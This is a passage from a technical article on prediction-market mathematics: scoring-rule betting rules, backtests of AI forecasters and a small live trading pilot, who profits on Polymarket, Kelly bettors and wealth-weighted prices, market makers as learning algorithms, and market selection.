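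The earlier trade from 50% to 60%, with *b* = 100, gains $18.23 if the event happens and loses $22.31 if it does not. If 60% is correct, the expected profit is 0.6 × 18.23 − 0.4 × 22.31 = $2.01. Stopping at 55% would earn $1.50 on average, because the trader would pass up contracts that cost less than 60 cents and are worth 60. Continuing to 65% would earn $1.47 on average, and to 70% would lose 24 cents, because the contracts bought above 60 cents cost more than they are worth.

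Even if the 60% forecast is wrong, the trade makes money on average as long as the true chance is above 55.04%. In that range, a forecast of 60% also has a lower expected log loss than one of 50%. In general, the trader's expected profit is *b* times the amount by which their forecast reduces the expected log loss, so the sponsor pays for the improvement in the forecast. The Kelly bettor's growth rate comes from the same calculation. At a fixed price of 50 cents, a Kelly stake on a correct 60% forecast raises the logarithm of wealth by 0.0201 on average, which is the $2.01 divided by 100.

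The argument assumes that the trader cares only about the average profit on this trade. A trader may prefer to leave the price at a value other than their forecast if they plan to trade again later, have another bet that depends on the price, or can't afford a 40% chance of losing $22.31 for an average gain of $2.01.

### A betting rule for order books

In an order book, how far a purchase moves the price depends on other traders' offers. Moving it from 50 to 60 cents might take ten contracts or a hundred thousand. A trader therefore has to choose the size of a bet separately from the forecast, and for someone with imperfect forecasts on many questions, that choice can determine whether they make any money.

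A trader might consider ten contracts, all priced at 50 cents. On nine of them the trader forecasts 51% when the true chance is 46%. On the tenth the trader forecasts 80%, which is correct. The forecasts are more accurate than the prices on average, because the large improvement on the tenth contract outweighs being slightly worse on the other nine. But if the trader buys 100 of each contract, they can expect to lose $4 on each of the nine and gain $30 on the tenth, for a total loss of $6. If they instead buy 10 contracts for every percentage point by which their forecast exceeds the price, they buy 10 of each of the nine and 300 of the tenth, and can expect to gain $86.40.

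Gu and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind exists for every strictly proper scoring rule. It needs only the forecast and the price. For the Brier score, the rule is to bet in proportion to the edge. A trader who buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts at price *q* has an expected profit of

2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*) = [(*q* − *t*)² − (*p* − *t*)²] + (*p* − *q*)²

Multiplying out both sides confirms that they are equal. The expression in square brackets is the score gap, which is how much better the forecast's expected Brier score is than the price's. The last term is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far apart the forecast and the price are. For the Brier score, it is their squared difference, which is never negative.

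The full theorem subtracts a third term, the liquidity loss. This is the extra money the trader pays because the order uses up the cheapest offers and has to continue at worse prices. If the trader wants 6,010 contracts and only 5,010 are available at 74 cents, buying the last thousand at 75 cents costs an extra $10. The result is

expected profit = score gap + Bregman divergence − liquidity loss

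A forecast that beats the price has a positive score gap, so its expected profit is also positive as long as the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss. In the theorem, "enough liquidity" means this condition holds. If the order book is too thin, a trader can shrink every bet by the same factor, which usually reduces the liquidity loss faster than the profit.

For other scoring rules, the bet comes from a convex function *G*, which curves upward like a bowl. Every proper scoring rule has such a function. The trader's position is the slope of *G* at the forecast minus its slope at the price. The divergence is how far *G* lies above its tangent line at the forecast, measured at the price. Under log loss, the position in each outcome is ln *p* − ln *q*, up to a constant factor.

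LMSR is a special case in which the last two terms cancel. In the trade from 50% to 60%, the trader buys 40.55 contracts. At 50 cents each, they would cost $20.27 and earn $4.05 on average if 60% is correct. The score gap accounts for $2.01 of this profit and the divergence for $2.04. But LMSR raises the price during the purchase, so the contracts cost $22.31. The extra $2.04 is the liquidity loss, and it reduces the average profit to $2.01. In an order book with enough contracts on offer at 50 cents, the trader would average the full $4.05.

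The divergence also explains how a poor forecast can make money. When the forecast is 90%, the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%, the score gap is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. Adding the divergence, 0.4² = 0.16, gives an expected profit of 0.08. A trader who disagrees with the price in the right direction can therefore expect to profit, even when the forecast goes too far.

### Which scoring rule?

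For a single Yes/No contract, the theorem implies little more than that a trader should buy Yes when the forecast is above the price and No when it is below. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this case is easy. The theorem is more useful when a trader bets on several questions, or on an event with three or more outcomes.

They illustrate the harder case with an event that has three possible outcomes:

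| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Both the forecast and the price are badly wrong, but the forecast is slightly better under the Brier score. A Kelly bettor who divides their whole bankroll according to the forecast puts 64 cents of each dollar on A, 32 on B and 4 on C, and gets back 72 cents on average. Scaled up, the Brier rule's bets are 32 No contracts on A, 44 Yes contracts on B and 12 No contracts on C. They cost $21.60 and make an average profit of $14.

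Gu and colleagues blame the loss on the Kelly bettor's assumption that the forecast is correct, but the choice of scoring rule also matters. This forecast is worse than the price under log loss because it gave only 4% to the most likely outcome. A Kelly bettor's growth rate is the price's expected log loss minus the forecast's, so a forecaster who beats the price under log loss makes money on average with Kelly stakes. The example shows that a forecaster who beats the price under one scoring rule can lose money with a betting rule derived from another.

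A second theorem proves that any rule that always turns a better score into an expected profit must produce nearly the same bets as this one when the forecast is close to the price. The exceptions are that traders can multiply all their bets by a constant, or add the same number of contracts on every outcome, which doesn't change the profit because each full set costs $1 and returns $1. The guarantee is only that the expected profit is positive, so a trader who knew the true chances could earn more with other bets.

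### Tests on AI forecasts, and $200 on Kalshi

The decomposition holds for actual outcomes as well as for expected ones. Over any set of settled contracts, the trader's average profit equals the realized score gap plus the average divergence minus the average liquidity loss. Calculating these terms doesn't require knowing the true probabilities, so Gu and colleagues could test the decomposition on past markets.

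The analysis used 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI forecasters, counting the same language model with a different prompt as a separate forecaster. Each forecaster had covered at least 600 settled events on Kalshi and Polymarket. Trades were simulated at the bid and asking prices recorded at the time of the forecast, on the assumption that the trades did not move those prices.

Five of the forecasters had a better Brier score than the market, and the Brier rule made money for all five, with returns of 26% to 39% on the money staked. The best was a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 38.9% return consisted of 11.7 points from the score gap and 27.2 from the divergence. A version of GPT-5.5 appeared to score slightly worse than the market but still returned 16.8%, because its forecasts differed from the prices by more. Of the other 12, Gemma 4 31B lost 6.8%, and the remaining 11 had returns too close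 to zero to distinguish from luck.

All three betting strategies made money for the five accurate forecasters. An equal bet on every market returned roughly 2% to 9%, a simple weighting modelled on Kelly's formula returned 11% to 18%, and the Brier rule clearly beat both, although some of the smaller returns may be luck. Gu and colleagues describe the Brier rule, their own approach, as the only strategy that reliably turned accuracy into profit, but their figures support the weaker claim that it earned the most.

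The full Kelly criterion, which reinvests winnings, lost the entire bankroll for most of the forecasters but returned more than 1,200% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are weak evidence against Kelly betting, because if the simulations followed the formula printed in the paper, their bets were often far larger than the criterion allows. The printed formula is |*p* − *q*|/(1 − *q*) for both Yes and No bets, and the paper allows borrowing when the result exceeds 1. With a forecast of 85% and a price of 95 cents, that formula stakes twice the trader's wealth on No, whereas the correct Kelly stake is about 11%.

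In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters when accuracy is held fixed. They generated four artificial forecasters for 27,516 real markets. All four had the same Brier score but disagreed with the price by different amounts. When all four beat the market by the same margin, the Brier rule returned between 38% and 49%. When all four were worse than the market by that margin, it lost between 30% and 77%. The log-loss rule lost less in every case because it bets less on the largest disagreements.

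Simulations can't show whether a trader would have found anyone to trade with at those prices. To test this, the team gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours the agent looked for contracts due to close in 2 to 14 days, asked the model for a probability and adjusted its positions according to the Brier rule. It skipped contracts on whether a person would mention a certain word, which language models forecast badly, and stopped trading three hours before an event was decided.

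The agent ended with $360.67, a return of 80%, after paying $26.31 in fees. Exchange users filled 236 of its 396 orders. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi's research arm, present the pilot as a check that the rule can make money despite spreads, fees and unfilled orders. They say it was too small to show a lasting advantage.

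Because the agent kept adjusting its positions, it could profit by predicting where the price would go next, whether or not the new price was more accurate. It won only 50.9% of its trades.

### Retail traders with a winning record

Large trading records contain the same mismatch between win rates and profits. Joshua Della Vedova analysed 222 million Polymarket trades in a 2026 paper, excerpted in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*. Retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money. Automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time but earned $133 million, and were the only group to profit overall.

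Della Vedova splits each trade into direction (whether the trader bought the side that won) and execution (how good a price the trader got). A trader who buys a winning contract at 50 cents makes 50 cents, while one who waits until the outcome looks clearer and pays 85 cents makes only 15. Among human traders, the two skills were almost unrelated, with differences in one accounting for less than 1% of the differences in the other. Traders who were often right tended to buy late, after the price had already moved toward the outcome.

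This fits the formula for expected profit. A trader who buys the same number of contracts each time, at an average of 54 cents, and wins 51.3% of the time loses 2.7 cents per contract. Della Vedova measures accuracy by how often traders win, whereas Gu and colleagues compare a stated probability with the price at that moment. Nobody recorded the Polymarket traders' probabilities, so the data can't show whether a retail trader lost money despite having a better forecast than the price.

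A market maker should also expect a win rate near 50%. The maker in Kalshi's example earns 3 cents on each pair of contracts. One contract in the pair always wins and the other loses, so the maker is right exactly half the time. The theorem of Gu and colleagues doesn't cover this kind of profit, because it assumes that a trader pays for liquidity, while a maker is paid to provide it.

But the spread may explain only a minority of the automated traders' advantage, because about 70% of that advantage came from better timing, according to Quantpedia's summary. On average, automated traders bought more than eight days before the contract settled, and casual traders about three. Della Vedova's *Execution, not Information* counts early buying as execution. Yet someone who bought at 50 cents before the price climbed to 85 may have had a better forecast than the market. The direction score is the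 same for that trader as for someone who bought the same contract at 85.

*Prediction Versus Execution* (LeCompte, 2026) defines a "bot" as any account with more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total, which could include a busy person. It counts 73,935 bots and 1.3 million "active retail" accounts, which had made 10 to 1,000 trades. People who lose money may give up before their thousandth trade, so sorting accounts by number of trades could make the bots look more skilful than they are.

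Della Vedova also looked at 14.1 million stock option contracts. Direction and execution were again nearly independent, but the more accurate traders were also more profitable. He attributes the difference to the extra choices options offer, since traders also choose the expiry date and the level the share price has to reach.

### How concentrated the profits are

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all gains. Successful traders mostly posted limit orders (makers), while unsuccessful traders mostly used market orders (takers).

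The 76.5% is a share of the winners' gains only. Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less* reports that the study covered 2.4 million users and that 69% of accounts lost money. If all the rest made a profit, the top 1% of them would be about 7,400 accounts, probably held by fewer people.

*Polymarket Users* (2026), the page that accompanies Akey and colleagues' data, defines profit as an account's cash plus the market value of the contracts it still holds, so profit here includes gains that may disappear before a contract settles. The main figures also include suspected wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to inflate their volume.

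If most accounts lose money, that doesn't prove that most people forecast badly. A trader who buys only one 10-cent contract has a 90% chance of losing even if the price is exactly right. Profits will also be somewhat concentrated when a few people bet far more than everyone else.

The finding about limit orders is harder to attribute to chance. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, describes an earlier version of the paper, with data up to October 2025. In that version, an account that only posted offers was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one that only accepted them. The contracts bought by the top 2% of traders paid 8 to 15 cents more on average than they had cost. The usual spread in a busy market is only 1 or 2 cents, so these traders were probably doing more than collecting spreads.

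Edelstein concludes that the winners are not just lucky, but the 8 to 15 cents can't establish that. A trader's profit on a settled contract is its payout minus its cost, so the traders with the highest profits will have bought contracts that paid more than they cost, even if everyone chose by tossing a coin. Skilled traders should keep profiting from one period to the next. Akey and colleagues found that monthly performance persisted only modestly, and they warn that even this may come from the way traders enter and leave the sample.

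Makers can also profit from other traders' habits. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that traders bought too much Yes in markets that mostly settled No. If a contract has a 10% chance of paying and a maker sells it at 13 cents, the maker earns 3 cents on average. The maker needs no special knowledge of the event, only the general rule that Yes is too expensive in such markets. That rule amounts to a better forecast than the price, and the maker profits from it as from any other better forecast.

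The theorem of Gu and colleagues concerns what a trader with a better forecast can earn by following a particular betting rule. Neither Polymarket study contradicts it, because both studies observed trades but not the forecasts behind them, and most traders were probably not following that rule. The studies do weaken the idea that a high profit identifies a good forecaster, since an account can also make money from the spread, from buying early or from one lucky bet.

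*Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tested copying successful accounts on Polymarket, in simulation and with real trades, and concluded that an account's past profits do not reliably lead to later profits for the account or its copiers. Even someone copying a skilled trader has to buy at the price left after that trader's purchase. If the trader pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents and moves the price to 60, the copier pays 60 and makes nothing on average.

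## Why the market need not know how a forecast was made

People who call prediction markets strategy-agnostic may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the exchange accepts orders regardless of how traders arrived at them. A stronger claim is that methods gain or lose influence over the price depending on how well they forecast. The strongest is that the price ends up nearly as accurate as the best method in the market, even if nobody knew beforehand which method was best.

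A prediction market can accept orders without knowing how a forecast was made because its trading rules require a stake but no reasons. Chen and Vaughan point out that under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a trader can move the prices to any set of probabilities that gives every outcome a chance above zero.

A market could accept every method and still produce useless prices. A random number generator with $1 million can move the price as far as an excellent forecaster with $1 million. Claims about influence and accuracy therefore need proof, and any proof must make assumptions about how people bet.

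*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves both under simple assumptions. Every trader makes Kelly bets and takes the price as given, without using it to infer what other people know. An auctioneer finds the price at which the orders for Yes and No match, and keeps none of the money.

### The price is an average weighted by wealth

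Let *w*ᵢ be trader *i*'s share of all the money in the market, *p*ᵢ the trader's forecast and *q* the price of Yes. A Kelly bettor whose forecast is above the price stakes (*p*ᵢ − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of their wealth on Yes. Each contract costs *q*, so the trader buys

*w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)) Yes contracts.

A trader whose forecast is below the price stakes (*q* − *p*ᵢ)/*q* of their wealth on No. Each of those contracts costs 1 − *q*, so the trader buys

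*w*ᵢ(*q* − *p*ᵢ) / (*q*(1 − *q*)) No contracts.

The exchange creates contracts in pairs, so the two totals must be equal. The denominators are the same and cancel, which leaves ∑*w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *q*) = 0 over all traders. Since the shares of wealth add up to 1,

*q* = ∑*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

The price is the average forecast, weighted by wealth. If a statistical model, an expert and an AI tool have $300 each and forecast 80%, 60% and 40%, the price is 60 cents:

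| Trader | Forecast | Bet at 60 cents | Wealth after Yes | Wealth after No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 80% | $150 on Yes (250 contracts) | $400 | $150 |
| Expert | 60% | None | $300 | $300 |
| AI tool | 40% | $100 on No (250 contracts) | $200 | $450 |

If the outcome is Yes, the three will own 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 of the money. If they then make the same forecasts for another event, its price will be 64.4 cents, because the model now has more money to bet and the AI tool has less.

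### Wealth changes by Bayes' rule

The wealth in the table follows a simple rule. A trader who stakes (*p*ᵢ − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of their wealth on Yes wins (1 − *q*)/*q* dollars for every dollar staked if the event happens. Their wealth becomes

*w*ᵢ(1 + (*p*ᵢ − *q*)/*q*) = *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ/*q*

If the event does not happen, they lose the stake and have *w*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/(1 − *q*) left. The same two expressions hold for a trader who bought No. Each outcome therefore multiplies a trader's wealth by the probability they gave it, divided by its market price. The model gave 80% to an outcome priced at 60%, so its wealth grew by a third.

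This is also Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. A statistician might believe that one of the three forecasters has the right probabilities and start by giving each a one-in-three chance. After a Yes, the statistician multiplies the model's chance by 0.8 and divides by 0.6, the overall probability of a Yes. The result is 4/9, the same as the model's share of the money.

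Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market with 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and random beliefs about how often an event occurs. Although the bettors never changed their beliefs, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, because money moved to the bettors whose beliefs matched it. After 10 occurrences in 15 trials, the wealthiest bettors believed the frequency was about two-thirds.

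### Nearly as good as the best trader

The bound on the market's error follows from multiplying these changes together. Let *L*ᵢ be trader *i*'s total log loss over a series of events, and *L* the total log loss of the market price. Since log loss is a negative logarithm, multiplying all of a trader's probabilities for the actual outcomes gives exp(−*L*ᵢ). Multiplying the market's gives exp(−*L*). A trader who began with a share *w*ᵢ of the money therefore ends with

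*w*ᵢ exp(*L* − *L*ᵢ)

Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

*L* ≤ *L*ᵢ + ln(1/*w*ᵢ)

The inequality holds for every trader, including the best one. The market's regret, meaning its extra log loss compared with the best trader in hindsight, is therefore at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's starting share. The proof makes no assumption about where forecasts come from or how events unfold, so it would hold even if someone chose the outcomes to make the market do badly.

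In the three-trader market, suppose each trader repeats the same forecast for ten events and eight of them happen:

| | Total log loss | Final share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 5.00 | 69.7% |
| Expert | 5.92 | 27.9% |
| AI tool | 8.35 | 2.4% |
| Market price | 5.74 | |

The market's loss exceeds the model's by 0.74, within the limit of ln 3, or 1.10. The price for the eleventh event is 73.4 cents, although no input to the market identified the model as the best of the three.

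The limit rises when the best forecaster starts with little money:

| Best trader's starting share | Maximum regret | Per event, over 10 events | Per event, over 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.10 | 0.11 | 0.0011 |
| One thousandth | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.0069 |

Over ten events, the guarantee for the trader with a thousandth of the money is almost useless. Even if that trader were always certain and always right, the price could have a log loss of 0.69 per event, the same as answering 50% every time. Over a thousand events, the difference in starting wealth hardly matters.

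There is also a limit in the other direction. The traders' final shares add up to 1, which means that

exp(−*L*) = ∑*w*ᵢ exp(−*L*ᵢ)

The right-hand side is an average, so it can't exceed its largest term. In a market of full Kelly bettors with a fixed pool of money, the price's total log loss can therefore come close to the best trader's, but it can't be lower.

### Market makers as learning algorithms

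Chen and Vaughan proved that the formulas behind automated market makers correspond to machine-learning algorithms for combining expert advice.

Such an algorithm divides its weight among *N* experts before each round. Each expert then has a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm's loss is the weighted average of these. The aim is a total loss not much higher than the best expert's, whatever the losses turn out to be. The well-known Weighted Majority algorithm makes expert *i*'s weight proportional to exp(−*ηL*ᵢ), where *L*ᵢ is the expert's total loss so far and *η* sets how quickly the weights react to losses.

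An LMSR price has the same form: it is proportional to exp(*x*ᵢ/*b*), where *x*ᵢ is the number of contracts on outcome *i* that traders hold. To turn the market maker into a learning algorithm, Chen and Vaughan assign each expert to an outcome and represent each loss as a sale. If expert *i* has a loss of 0.5, a simulated trader sells 0.5*ε* contracts on outcome *i* to the market maker, for some small *ε*. The LMSR prices are then exactly the Weighted Majority weights, with *η* = *ε*/*b*.

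The limit on the sponsor's loss becomes a limit on the algorithm's regret. If the sponsor can lose at most *B*, the regret over *T* rounds is at most

*B*/*ε* + *εφT*/2

where *φ* measures how sharply prices respond to trades. With a very small *ε* the weights adapt too slowly, and with a large one they overreact. The best choice gives a regret of at most √(2*BφT*). For LMSR, *B* is *b* ln *N* and *φ* is 2/*b*, so *b* cancels out and the limit is 2√(*T* ln *N*). With ten experts, that is 0.096 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.0096 over 100,000.

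"Follow the Regularized Leader" algorithms give more weight to experts who have done better so far, but penalize extreme weights so that the weights change gradually. Without the penalty, the algorithm would put all its weight on the best expert so far, and if two experts took turns being wrong, it could pick the wrong one in every round. Chen and Vaughan show that every market maker with a convex cost function is an algorithm of this type, with the cost function determining the penalty. For example, a market maker based on the Brier score corresponds to online gradient descent, another standard learning method.

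The experts in this result are the possible outcomes, not the traders. Chen and Vaughan show that the formula is a sound way to learn from a series of trades, but not that its price will be nearly as good as the best trader's forecast. From the same starting price, buying a given number of contracts raises the LMSR price by the same amount, whoever buys them. Bad forecasters lose influence over the price only when they run out of money or stop trading.

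### Prices that no fast program can exploit

Beygelzimer and colleagues compare the price with the traders actually in the market. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to every trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly.

Garrabrant and colleagues study uncertainty about mathematics. Someone may know how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π without knowing whether it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it requires people to be certain of everything that follows logically from what they know. The researchers instead treat probabilities as the prices of contracts that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true. Each day a slow process proves more theorems, and the market posts new prices at which traders can buy or sell.

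A trader here is a program that turns the history of prices into a list of trades each day. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It exploits the market if, across the outcomes consistent with the theorems proved so far, its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the price of a contract on "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one contract a day. It would risk only a limited amount before the proof appeared, and would gain another 50 cents every day afterward.

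Garrabrant and colleagues call a set of prices a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it, and they prove that an algorithm can produce such prices. For any one trader, there are prices at which that trader would not trade. So the algorithm combines many traders into one "supertrader", adds more each day, and looks for prices that leave the supertrader no profitable strategy.

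This works only if each trader's orders change smoothly with the price. For example, a contract could be on the statement "this contract costs less than 50 cents". A trader who buys at any price below 50 cents and sells at any other price will want to trade at every price. If their purchases instead shrink gradually to zero as the price rises to 50 cents, and turn into sales above it, they won't want to trade at 50 cents.

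Many useful properties follow, usually because a program could make unlimited money if they didn't hold. If the price of a statement moved between 40 and 60 cents forever, a program could keep buying low and selling high, so the price must eventually settle. If a fast program can generate a list of true statements, their prices must approach $1 as the program lists them, perhaps long before anyone proves them. If no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

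Logical induction is the most general of these results because nobody has to list the good methods in advance, but it sacrifices speed. Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful guarantee of how soon the prices become accurate, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The theorem also doesn't imply that Kalshi's or Polymarket's prices are free of exploitable patterns, because the algorithm can calculate how every program would respond to a price before posting it, and an exchange can't do that with its customers.

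### Few bets, new money and different stakes

The guarantee for Kelly bettors applies to a market of people if they meet its assumptions. The most important assumption is that they bet many times. Before the first contract settles, the weights reflect only how much money people brought, which may be unrelated to their skill.

A market can take a long time to sort good forecasters from bad ones. If events happen half the time, a trader who always says 50% grows richer relative to one who always says 60%, but it takes about 113 settled contracts for the ratio of their wealth to change tenfold. Against a trader who always says 55%, it takes about 460. Football matches can supply that many results in a season, while presidential elections would take centuries.

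Traders don't have to bet on every contract, however. Skipping one leaves their wealth unchanged, as if their forecast had equalled the price, so the bound applies to the contracts they do trade. A weather specialist with a thousandth of the money limits the market's extra loss on the weather contracts they trade to 6.9, regardless of how political contracts turn out.

The proof also assumes that no money enters or leaves the market. On a real exchange, losing traders can deposit more and winners can withdraw their profits. If deposits increase the total money in the market tenfold, the bound rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, which is small when spread over thousands of contracts. But if deposits add 1% to the total after every contract, the bound keeps rising by about 0.01 per contract, and the price may never become as accurate as the best forecaster.

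*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes an economy in which people die and others replace them, so those with the most accurate beliefs often die before they can profit from them. Prices reflect the views of rich people who were right in the past.

New money can also help when the world changes. Suppose the three traders bet on 100 events, 80 of which happen, and the frequency then falls to 40%, the probability the AI tool has given all along. By then the AI tool has less than a trillionth of the model's wealth. It would need about 88 more events to catch up with the model, and in practice it would be bankrupt. A newcomer with the same forecast and fresh money could correct the price much sooner.

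If traders don't make Kelly bets, the price may not equal their average belief weighted by wealth. As *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) recounts, the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that when traders care only about average profit, the price gives only partial information about their average belief. Suppose people who think the chance is 71% own 70% of the money, and people who think it is 5% own the rest. If everyone stakes all their money, the price is 70 cents. Kelly bettors with the same beliefs and wealth would set it at 51 cents, which matches their wealth-weighted average belief of 51%.

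If even one trader makes Kelly bets at the market price, the market's log loss can't exceed that trader's by more than ln(1/*w*), however badly everyone else bets. The proof uses only that trader's gains and the fact that nobody can own more than all the money. The bound doesn't cover a better forecaster who stakes too much or too little, so the price may not reflect that person's forecasts. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a Kelly bettor might take money from someone with a better record, making the price less accurate, and suggest that exchanges could offer Kelly betting as an option.

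### Do better forecasters end up with the wealth?

The market selection hypothesis is the idea that trading moves wealth to people with accurate beliefs. The usual argument is that traders who know which events are likely win money from those who don't, and eventually set the price. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that this happens if traders are otherwise alike and the market is complete, meaning that they can bet separately on every possible outcome.

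Being otherwise alike includes saving at the same rate. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

ln(discount factor) − relative entropy

The discount factor measures patience. In the main example, it is the fraction of wealth that a trader reinvests each period instead of spending. Relative entropy is how much higher a trader's expected log loss is than that of someone who knows the true probabilities. A trader with a lower index than another trader eventually loses their whole share of the market.

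A patient trader can therefore outlast a better forecaster. Suppose an event has a 50% chance each period. One trader knows this and reinvests 98% of their wealth, while another thinks the chance is 57% and reinvests 99%. Their survival indexes are −0.0202 and −0.0199, so the worse forecaster ends up with nearly all the money and the price approaches 57 cents. A skilled trader who withdraws winnings from a prediction market to pay rent is in the same position as the first trader.

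In incomplete markets, selection can fail even among equally patient traders. Blume and Easley describe an overly optimistic trader who comes to dominate by saving too much. Real prediction markets are incomplete because exchanges list contracts on only some questions. A trader can't profit directly from a good forecast if no contract depends on it.

A trader's accuracy also has to be compared with that of rivals. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) studied traders who keep learning from outcomes, and proved that a trader survives only if their regret stays within a fixed amount of every rival's. A learning algorithm whose regret grows so slowly that its average error per bet falls to zero can still lose its entire share of the wealth.

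A no-regret algorithm loses to a Bayesian who starts with a finite list of possible models, if the correct model is on the list. If the correct model is missing, the Bayesian's regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of bets, and the no-regret algorithm wins. Tiny random errors in the Bayesian's updating have the same effect. Easley and colleagues suggest following the Bayesian method while running a no-regret algorithm alongside it, and switching to that algorithm if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

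The price can be wrong even when the market selects the most accurate trader. If no trader has the correct probability, the price in Blume and Easley's example converges to the belief closest to it, as measured by relative entropy. With forecasts of 30% and 80% and a true chance of 60%, the trader who says 80% wins all the money. The price settles 20 points too high, although a weighted average of the two forecasts could have given 60%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies this as a conflict between market selection and the wisdom of crowds, because selecting one winner removes the opposite errors that would have cancelled out.

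The average of many forecasts can be far more accurate than most of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online contest called ProbabilitySports, in which the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of participants.

### What fractional Kelly betting changes

Traders who stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount keep more opinions in the market. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction *λ* of the Kelly bet is the same as making a full Kelly bet on the forecast *λp* + (1 − *λ*)*q*, where *p* is the trader's forecast and *q* is the market price. Betting less therefore amounts to partly trusting the market. For example, a trader who forecasts 80% when the price is 60 cents, and bets half the Kelly stake, makes the same bet as a full Kelly bettor who forecasts 70%.

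The price is still an average, but each trader's weight is now their wealth multiplied by their fraction. If the statistical model in the first example halves its stake while the other two do not, the price falls from 60 to 56 cents. The price also adjusts more slowly to a cautious forecaster. The bound on the market's extra log loss becomes ln(1/*w*)/*λ*, so half-Kelly betting doubles it, to 2.2 for a trader with a third of the money and 13.8 for one with a thousandth.

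When traders bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount, recent events have more influence on the price. In a simulation with 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled near 50%. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the price closely followed a weighted frequency in which each outcome counted 4% less than the one after it. This price could adapt faster if the true frequency changed, but it is needlessly noisy when the frequency is constant.

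In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated a market with two traders, one forecasting 30% and the other 80%, when the true chance was 60%. They ran each simulation 1,000 times, with 100,000 bets per run. With full Kelly bets, only the trader who said 80% survived. When both staked 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived and the average price was close to 60 cents, which requires the trader who said 30% to hold about 40% of the money on average. Kets and colleagues conjectured that the average price approaches the true probability as the stakes become very small.

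A later mathematical analysis, *Far from the Madding Crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2016), was less favourable. It found that in markets with two fractional Kelly traders, the average price does not equal the true probability, except in special cases. If both forecasts are too high or both are too low, the trader with the closer forecast takes all the money, however small the stakes. Both traders can survive only if their forecasts are on opposite sides of the truth and the less accurate trader bets cautiously enough. At realistic levels of caution, the remaining error was large compared with the price's normal fluctuations.

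In the published version of their paper, Bottazzi and Giachini (2019) still conclude that prices are not always closer to the truth than every surviving trader's belief. But they also find that when more than one trader survives, the average price has a lower relative entropy than any individual belief. By that measure, a market of cautious bettors can be more accurate than its best forecaster, which a market of full Kelly bettors can't be.

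## How information gets into the price, and whose it is

The Kelly bettors in these models have fixed beliefs. Real traders watch the price, and when it moves without public news, they have reason to think that someone has private information.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of a society's useful knowledge is scattered in small pieces among many people, so no central planner could collect it. Prices combine this knowledge because people buy and sell according to what they know. Everyone else can then respond to the price without learning the reasons behind it.

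*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes how traders' information gets into the price in a prediction market. A trader who thinks the price is too low buys, which raises it. The others see the rise, try to infer what the buyer knew, combine that with what they already know, and trade in turn. This continues until nobody has anything left to reveal.

Suppose Ann and Bill each toss a coin and see only their own. A contract pays $1 if both coins land heads, and an automated market maker opens the price at 25 cents. If Ann sees heads, she thinks the chance is 50% and buys until the price reaches 50 cents. Bill can infer from her buying that she saw heads. If his coin also shows heads, he knows the contract will pay and buys until the price is close to $1. If it shows tails, he sells until the price is close to zero. After these two trades, the price reflects both coins,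 though each trader saw only one.

### A contract on matching coins

Now suppose the contract pays if the two coins match. Whichever side Ann saw, Bill's coin has a 50% chance of matching it, and Bill is in the same position. At a price of 50 cents neither has any reason to trade, so neither learns anything and the price never moves, even though together they know whether the coins match.

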